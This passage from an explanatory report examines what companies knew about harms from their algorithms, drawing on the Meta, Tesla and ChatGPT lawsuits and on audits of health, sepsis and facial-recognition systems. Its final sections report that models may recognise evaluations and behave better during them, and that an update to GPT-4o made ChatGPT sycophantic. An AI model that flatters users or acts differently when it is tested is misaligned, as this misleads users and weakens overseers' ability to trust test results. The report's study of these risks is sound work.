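On 9 June 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who had presided over the trial, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The main legal dispute was over section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl had told the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. saw. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she concluded that section 230 doesn't cover a company's design choices, and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content.

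Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes Kuhl's ruling as finding substantial evidence that Meta showed "a willful and conscious disregard" for young users' rights and safety. The passage it quotes about YouTube is milder and refers to evidence that the company put profits ahead of safety concerns. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) also reports that Kuhl found ample evidence for the punitive award. But substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable jury could accept, so the finding does not mean that Kuhl independently established what anyone at Meta was thinking.

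Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, according to ABC News (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Both were to set out their arguments later. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP reports that Meta had argued after the trial that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, not from the design. A commentary from AEI likewise accuses her lawyers of evading section 230 and the First Amendment by treating the apps as defective goods.

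The argument affects how much the internal research proves. If researchers found that teenage girls felt worse after looking at other people's photographs, that harm depends on content as well as design. A lawyer for Meta could argue that the finding gave the company no notice that endless scrolling was dangerous in itself. That reply is weaker against the experts' warning about beauty filters, because Meta supplied the filters.

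### The states' cases against Meta

On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled consumers in New Mexico about the safety of its platforms and had endangered children. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023 after an undercover investigation of child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram. Crowell & Moring report that the jury deliberated for less than a day and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. The total was $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. Meta has said it will appeal.

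The New Mexico suit was a consumer protection case, so the verdict is not a second finding of negligence. The Los Angeles jury saw internal research on teenagers' habits and body image, while the New Mexico jury saw internal messages and documents that the state offered as proof that Meta had ignored warnings about child exploitation. Some concerned Meta's decision to encrypt chats by default, which people inside the company had warned would make it harder to investigate predators. They could foresee this without understanding any model, because encryption by design stops investigators from reading messages.

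The New Mexico jury also heard from a witness from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of online child abuse. The witness testified that Meta relied too heavily on AI to moderate its platforms and so produced large numbers of "junk" reports that were useless to investigators. Recipients could see that the reports were useless even if nobody could say why the software had generated them. If the centre complained to Meta at the time, Meta had notice, based on the model's output, that a model it was running was failing.

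A much larger group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). He was accusing Meta of something like wilful blindness, or deliberate ignorance.

Meta agreed to settle a week after Béjar testified, so no jury decided whether he was right. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that the company also promised sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook. Clausen and Fernandez (2026) report in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* that the deal covers claims by 47 states. The sum is 2,800 times the award in *K.G.M.*, but a settlement contains no findings about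 what the company knew. Companies settle for many reasons, including the fear that a jury will get the facts wrong.

### Brian Boland on Meta's algorithms

The Los Angeles jurors also heard from Brian Boland, a former Meta vice-president, who testified on 19 February 2026 that even the company's experts don't understand how its algorithms work, according to Clough (2026), in *Meta Doesn't Understand Its Own Algorithms, Ex-VP Testifies*.

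Before K.G.M.'s trial, he had made a similar claim in a written statement to a US Senate committee, saying that technology companies "cannot accurately predict what their algorithms will do" (Boland, 2022, *Testimony of Brian Thomas Boland*). He said Facebook's engineers dealt with this by running A/B tests, in which some users get a changed version of the product and others keep the old one, and comparing the results. Boland likened this to crash-testing a car, which is also too complicated for its designers to predict everything that will happen on the road.

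If that is accurate, Meta's engineers could know a good deal about an algorithm's effects without being able to explain the algorithm. Suppose engineers change how a feed ranks posts, and teenagers who get the new version spend 20 minutes longer on the app after midnight. The engineers know that the change keeps teenagers up, and they can reverse it, even if they have no idea which of the model's millions of internal numbers caused the effect.

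What companies learn depends on what they measure. Boland told the senators that the standard measurements for product tests covered engagement and revenue but not safety. He also criticised averages, because an average can improve while the experience of a small group gets much worse. He preferred to look at the 99th percentile, the users who see more harmful material than 99 per cent of others. By his figures, one per cent of Facebook's potential American audience was 2.2 million people. The hospital in the triage example also made the mistake of relying on an average, its 94 per cent figure.

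Meta's lawyers had reasonable grounds for asking jurors to discount Boland's testimony. According to Digitpatrox's *The executive that helped build Meta's ad machine*, a repost of a court report by The Verge, he worked in advertising and partnerships and left the company in 2020. On cross-examination, Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones established that he hadn't worked on the teams studying youth safety. He also admitted that many of his concerns were about what users posted, which the jury had to ignore. Zuckerberg had testified the day before that Boland "developed some strong political opinions" towards the end of his time at Meta. Meta has repeatedly denied putting engagement ahead of users' well-being.

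Those replies concern Boland's credibility and Meta's motives, and none of them contradicts what he said about the algorithms. But Boland was a partnerships executive, so he is not the best witness to what Meta's machine-learning experts understand, even though he told the Senate that he was deeply embedded in product development. A court would do better to ask the engineers who built the ranking models, and to ask separately whether they can explain a given output, predict the effect of a change, and measure that effect afterwards.

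Boland also used "black box" in another sense, to describe Meta itself. Asked what he meant, he answered, "You don't know what's happening inside of it." Dinzeo (2026), in *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative*, contrasts this answer with the many internal documents that the jurors were reading. The problem here is secrecy, which a court can cure by ordering disclosure, whereas no court order would make a learned model easier to explain.

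The part of Boland's testimony most useful to a plaintiff was his account of what he told Zuckerberg. Boland said he told Zuckerberg he had seen data showing "harmful outcomes" from the algorithms, and suggested investigating further. He recalled Zuckerberg saying something like he hoped there were still things Boland was proud of. If a jury believed him, the chief executive had notice of possible harm and a proposal to find out more, whether or not the algorithms were opaque.

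### The 55 Facebook subsystems

Another well-known admission of ignorance came in March 2022, in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' personal data. The court had ordered Facebook to produce the information it held about the plaintiffs, and the two sides disagreed about whether it had complied. Daniel Garrie, an expert the court had appointed to resolve the dispute, asked two senior engineers what personal data 55 of Facebook's subsystems might hold.

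Facebook's engineers couldn't tell Garrie where all the user data was. "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question," said Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, according to the transcript that The Intercept reported. When Garrie asked for a diagram of where the data went, Zarashaw said that the engineers wrote little documentation and that "the code is its own design document often". In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the systems are sophisticated and that nobody should be surprised if no single engineer knows where every piece of user information is.

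This hearing concerned where data was stored and how it moved between systems, and neither engineer was discussing why a model recommended one post over another. People still sometimes cite it as proof that technology companies don't understand their algorithms. Zarashaw also said that a "significant team effort" could answer Garrie's question. Such an effort could work because people had written the code and other people could trace it. Reading a learned model's code would not explain its outputs in the same way.

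This makes it easier to blame the company for the storage problem under negligence law. A business that could have made the map but chose not to is much like a manufacturer that could have run a test but didn't.

The engineers' answers also suited their employer, which was resisting demands for more data and had an interest in showing that the search would be hard. That doesn't mean they were lying, and Zarashaw volunteered that he had found the lack of documentation "terrifying" when he joined. A leaked 2021 document is better evidence because Facebook employees wrote it for use inside the company, not to persuade a judge. They said they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how Facebook's systems used data, and they compared user data to ink poured into a lake.

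### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* accused the company of knowing a good deal about the limits of Autopilot and giving customers a different impression. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

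In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a crash in which a Model S on Autopilot killed a bystander. A Chinese news report, iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), says Tesla was ordered to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, says the jurors saw internal Tesla evidence and could compare the company's marketing of Autopilot with what the system did. CBT News reports that Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, says Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do.

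Under this theory, the plaintiffs needed evidence of what Autopilot couldn't handle and what drivers would believe about it, but nobody had to explain its individual decisions. If a company knows that its system may fail to stop at a junction and that drivers trust it enough to look away, it can foresee a crash like McGee's. *Benavides* is therefore mainly about a company's knowledge of its product's limits and its customers' habits, and has little to do with opacity.

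Tesla maintains that the car had no design defect and that Florida law doesn't make it liable for a driver's error. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury blamed the driver most, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The point about the driver's blame is weaker than it sounds, because a jury divides responsibility by comparing everyone's contribution to the crash but awards punitive damages for the defendant's own conduct, so a company could be a third responsible for a death and still have behaved very badly.

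Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026). In July the Chamber and other business groups filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which objects to a duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Judge Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court applied that cap to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the punitive award would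 fall to about $129 million.

### What the ChatGPT cases have and haven't established

The coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI have not yet produced a record about a large language model as detailed as the one in *K.G.M.*, but they could. In the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. One is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a teenager's parents filed in 2025 after he killed himself. OpenAI supported the petition, which Matthew Raine and the plaintiff in one other case opposed.

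Murphy decided that the cases were complex and suitable for one judge to manage. He made no finding about what ChatGPT did to anyone or what OpenAI knew. He also paused the cases until a judge took charge of them. During the pause, the parties could not file discovery motions, but they still had to negotiate over incomplete answers.

The plaintiffs' lawyers, who include two of the firms behind *K.G.M.*, wrote the petition attached to the order. Its factual claims are allegations, even those stated as fact, such as the claim that ChatGPT can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users.

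| What the plaintiffs allege | Evidence that would test the claim | What it could show about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing | Test plans, results and launch approvals, with their dates | What OpenAI had looked for, and what it found |
| Persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and flattery fostered psychological dependency | Design documents, and experiments that compared versions with and without these features | Whether staff noticed dependency or aimed at it |
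| ChatGPT often fails to recognise acute distress | Complete conversations, and the failure rate across a representative sample | Whether OpenAI knew the rate or could have measured it |
| The chatbot caused or worsened these users' delusions or suicidal thoughts | Medical records and expert evidence on each person | Nothing directly |

A study published after a user's death can help prove that chatbots are dangerous, but not that OpenAI knew this while the user was alive. The version of the model tested also matters. The plaintiffs say that all the cases they first asked to group involve the same version of ChatGPT. If so, one set of test results for that version could be relevant to every case. Results for an earlier model would show only that OpenAI had reason to check the later one.

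### Who chose the documents

What the public learns from these trials is selected in several ways. Somebody had to suffer an injury that a lawyer thought worth suing over. The defendant had to fight the case, whereas TikTok and Snap settled early with K.G.M. Then lawyers for each side searched the files and showed the jury the small part that helped them.

An internal chat from Meta can be read in two ways. "Oh good, we're going after under-13-year-olds now?" one employee wrote, and another called Zuckerberg's interest in the idea "gross". Read alone, the exchange looks like an admission that Instagram was recruiting children whom its own rules excluded. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that the defence suggested such remarks referred to possible products designed specifically for under-13s, which Meta later abandoned.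 Deciding between the two readings requires the rest of the conversation and Meta's product plans from the time.

Zuckerberg complained that the plaintiff's lawyers were mischaracterising documents, but he was selective too. To show that the company's culture was open, he pointed to records from around 2019 in which employees disagreed with him. Boland testified that the culture had later become closed. A handful of messages can't show what a company of that size was generally like.

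Showing a jury only selected messages is less misleading when the claim is that somebody gave a particular warning. Suppose a company's staff write a million messages about a product, and a plaintiff's lawyer shows the jury the 20 most alarming. If one of them is a safety researcher's report to the chief executive that the product is injuring children, the chief executive had notice, whatever the other 999,980 contain. But the jury needs those other messages to judge whether the response was reasonable. They might show that three other researchers had checked the report and found a mistake, or that the company had received 500 equally serious warnings about other things that month.

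Selection also distorts comparisons between companies. Meta's internal documents are unusually damaging partly because the company paid people to study teenagers and they wrote down what they found. A competitor that never studied its users would have far less to hand over in discovery, even if its app did just as much harm. A company may also have few damaging documents because lawyers influenced what its researchers put in writing, which was an issue in a separate ruling about Meta. So although court records can be good evidence that a company knew of a danger, a lack of damaging documents is weak evidence that there was no danger to find.

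## What outside audits found that operators had missed

Lawsuits uncover what a company wrote down, so they reveal little about faults that nobody there looked for. An audit, in which someone outside the team that runs a system tests how it behaves, can reveal such faults. A good audit also helps to show whether the company could have found the fault itself at a reasonable cost, which depends largely on whether it already had the data the auditors used.

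### A health-risk score that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

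The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

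The software's maker had trained it to predict patients' medical costs for the next year without using their race, assuming that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. A model that predicts their costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill they are.

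Checking the score against patients' actual costs, the usual method, would have revealed nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups. The Society of Actuaries had also used costs to judge the ten most widely used products, including this one. The maker would therefore have a strong defence under the customary standard that Choi describes, but its position is weaker under the ordinary standard. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, and the maker knew that its software predicted spending, so it could have connected the two facts without looking inside the model.

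The hospital had the health records, and the maker had even more data. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker with their results, the maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national dataset and confirmed the finding. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then trained the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. Their plan to include improvements in a later version doesn't show that any hospital received them.

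The hospital's doctors caught few of the software's mistakes, which would have weakened any argument that they were a safeguard against them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

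In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on close to 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the "area under the curve", the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Random scoring would get 50 per cent. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers measured 63 per cent, compared with the 76 to 83 per cent Epic had reported.

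The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study, but the two sides had measured different things. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

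The model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. HealthITAnalytics describes a later study in which the model was right 87 per cent of the time when researchers counted every prediction. The figure fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 53 per cent for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was partly picking up signs that doctors were already worried. An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis may be correct, but it doesn't get the patient treated sooner.

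Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems between 2023 and 2025. All four had adjusted the model before using it. Most of the researchers were independent of Epic but worked for organisations that run the model.

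This time the researchers' results supported the vendor's figures. Epic had reported 83 to 86 per cent from its own tests, and the researchers measured 82 to 92. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 65 to 84. The researchers also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major disparities beyond those explained by differences in sepsis rates.

A hospital that relied on the average could still make serious errors. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Even with thresholds chosen for each site, 74 to 87 per cent of the patients flagged at each one did not have sepsis.

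Each health system already had the scores and patient records on its own computers, and the analysis took four weeks. Preparing the data presumably took longer, and the researchers were experienced. Yet Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

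### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with, among other things, failing to check the accuracy of its facial recognition system before launch, during a pilot or afterwards (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, according to Progressive Grocer. Cameras compared shoppers with photographs of tens of thousands of people, most of whom the company suspected of crimes. When the system found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, often with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

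Rite Aid bought the system first from one vendor and later from another. According to the FTC, it asked neither for test results. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

The company's own logs contained plenty of evidence that the system was making bad matches. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the photograph. A photograph from a store in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of those alerts, and each time they marked the match as bad. An analyst could have found the problem by sorting the alerts by photograph and location,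 without knowing how the model recognised faces.

The logs also contained some evidence of who was most at risk. The system gave each match a confidence score, which store employees generally didn't see. Low scores were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for photographs filed under typically female names. In one case, employees called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her with a photograph that they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

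The FTC wrote that Rite Aid "was aware or should have been aware" of many false matches, which covers both actual and constructive knowledge. But the agency was enforcing a ban on unfair business practices, so it didn't have to prove negligence. A shopper suing for negligence would have to show that testing would have prevented her own false match, and she might still lose if humiliation was her only injury.

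Rite Aid disagreed with the FTC's allegations about facial recognition but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using the technology (Zahn, 2023, *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores after false accusations*). No court therefore decided whether the FTC was right, although much of the complaint draws on the company's own records.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City has tried to make employers find out how their hiring software behaves. The City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50 per cent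 of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

Few audits have come to light. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies with published audits, taken from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. That number is small for a city of New York's size, but it doesn't show what share of covered employers comply, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people, and employers initially decide for themselves whether they meet that test.

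In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers published the results. City officials hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

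The department relied mainly on complaints, and many of those never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, operators sent 75 per cent of the calls to the wrong place. An employer therefore can't infer much about its software from a lack of complaints to the city.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells audits of this kind, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why complaints were so rare or commit to fully investigating the Comptroller's 17 findings, so those remain potential violations.

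### In defence of the operators

Auditors choose what to measure, often after a problem has attracted attention. Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model have produced figures from 47 to 83 per cent, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of the variation comes from the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. The method also affects the result. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version at Michigan, they got 82 per cent by counting each hospital visit once, and 72 per cent by judging every 15-minute score separately over the whole stay. In a negligence case, each side's expert would probably present the figure that helped that side.

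A court can reduce this problem by asking which measure follows from how the operator used the system. A hospital installs sepsis alerts so that staff can act sooner, and it could have worked out before buying the model that alerts after treatment begins don't help. Likewise, a programme for sick people should select people who are sick. The choice between 82 and 72 is less obvious. Counting visits is better if an alert puts a patient on a watch list, and counting individual scores is better if a nurse has to respond to every alert.

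Small operators have a stronger excuse. A rural hospital that sees 60 sepsis cases a year might find that its model caught 36 of them, or 60 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be from 48 to 72 per cent. If only ten of the patients were over 80, the hospital would learn almost nothing about how well the model works for that group. It may not employ anyone who can do the analysis either. But it can ask the vendor for results from similar hospitals and pool its findings with theirs. The four health systems in the 2026 study pooled their findings without sharing patient data, because each analysed its own records and passed on only the results.

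A system can also do well in an audit that measures the wrong thing. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, points out that some vendors make sure their tools satisfy the rule, but a tool can do so and still predict much less accurately for one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are well qualified. The tool selects 40 men, all of them qualified, and 36 women, only 18 of them qualified, which is no better than picking women at random. The impact ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the rule, yet the tool has rejected 32 of the 50 qualified women and only ten of the 50 qualified men.

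The sepsis studies have a similar gap. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. The 82 per cent figure is accurate for the remaining patients, but a hospital would be wrong to apply it to all its patients.

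### When an operator should have known

Auditors found each of these faults by comparing a system's outputs with other records, so the systems' opacity is a poor excuse for missing them. But that doesn't mean every operator was careless. Rite Aid could have found its fault just by sorting a list, while the health-risk score looked sound until researchers thought to compare it with illness instead of cost.

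| Operator | What it already had | What a plaintiff could argue about its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital using the health-risk score before 2019 | Scores and health records that nobody had compared by race | It should have known, though the standard check showed no problem |
| Maker of that score before 2019 | National data, and the knowledge that its software predicted cost | It had reason to know, because research had already shown the racial gap in spending |
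| Hospital using Epic's first model before 2021 | Epic's figures and its own unexamined records | It should have known, if a reasonable hospital would have tested the model locally |
| The same hospital in 2025 | The same records, after several critical studies | It should have known, and actually knew if its staff had read the studies |
| Rite Aid in July 2020 | Thousands of alerts that employees had marked as false | It knew about false matches, and should have known how common they were |

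The two rows for Epic's first model differ only in date. Constructive knowledge grows as researchers publish, because a reasonable hospital follows research on the tools it uses and can repeat a published test much more easily than invent one. A hospital that still used the first version in 2025 was not necessarily careless. That version reached 84 per cent at the best of the four sites, so it may work acceptably in some places, but a hospital would need its own results to show that it works there.

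The cost of local testing is unlikely to be much of an excuse for a large hospital. Suppose a test costs $30,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault that causes one death every five years. At $5 million per death, the fault costs $1 million a year, so the test is worth about $100,000 in its first year if the fault is cheap to fix. For the rural hospital with 60 cases, the same test might reveal nothing, and reasonable care may require only asking Epic for results from similar hospitals.

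A family would still have to prove causation, which would be much easier if the nurses had come to rely on the alerts and checked patients less often when none appeared. The hospital would have had to study its nurses as well as its model to find out whether this had happened.

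## What AI developers can and cannot learn by testing their own models

The developer of a large language model knows how it trained the model and has records of millions of conversations, whereas a hospital that tests a supplier's sepsis model can't see how the supplier trained it. A court deciding what a reasonable developer should have known therefore needs some idea of what a developer's tests can show.

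### What developers check

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fuller public descriptions of this work. It explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score its responses. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers then run several checks on the refined model, and other large developers use broadly similar checks.

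| Check | What it can reveal | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) | Average skill, and failures that somebody has written a test for | Failures nobody thought of |
| Expert testers, who chat with the model or try to make it misbehave | Odd behaviour that is hard to score | Rare failures, because a few people can hold only so many conversations |
| A trial on a small share of users | How real people use the new version, and whether they prefer it | Harm that users don't notice or that they enjoy |
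| Monitoring of live use | Rare failures, and what people use the model for | Harm that happens after the conversation ends |
| Interpretability research (looking inside the model) | Causes of some behaviour | Most of what happens inside a large model |

In spring 2025, a bad test result didn't always stop a launch at OpenAI. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A developer that launches a model after such a test has shown a fault can argue that launching was still reasonable, but it can't claim that it didn't know about the fault.

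### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of conversations, and that a developer runs n independent tests. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value for which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, all n tests would come back clean less than one time in 20.

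After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in 10,000 conversations. If the public has 10 million conversations a day with the model, a perfect test result is consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean tests.

The figure of 3,000 failures a day is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the real number could be zero, so a plaintiff's lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that the developer "expected" that many. The developer would also be wrong to say that its tests had shown the model to be safe, because a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about ten times a day, and 10,000 tests would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

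The same tests are more useful to a company that uses the model to answer fewer questions. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day about doses, and the chain tests it on 10,000 realistic ones without a dangerous error. The upper limit on the failure rate is still three in 10,000, but that means at most 0.6 failures a day, or about four a week. That might still be too many, so the chain would have reason to add a pharmacist's check even after a perfect test result.

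### Why tests often don't resemble real use

The 3/n limit holds only if the tests are like a random sample of real conversations. They rarely are.

Test writers tend to produce many versions of the same idea. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each worded 100 ways, and a model that handles one wording of a situation handles them all, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.03 per cent to 3 per cent.

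Real conversations can also be much longer than a typical test question. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards needed strengthening to stay reliable in long conversations. In describing later work on the problem, it wrote that signs of danger can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A test made of single messages can't contain such signs, and it wouldn't have caught the pharmacy chatbot using a dog's weight from forty messages earlier.

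Some tests differ from real use on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests on conversations that the company chose because they were likely to go wrong, so that it could still measure improvement as the model got better. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's rules 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The share of real answers to suicidal users that broke the rules was presumably lower than 9 per cent, but nobody could work it out from this test.

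A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that such awareness might weaken the results of Anthropic's tests for misalignment (METR 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model may recognise those too.

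In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

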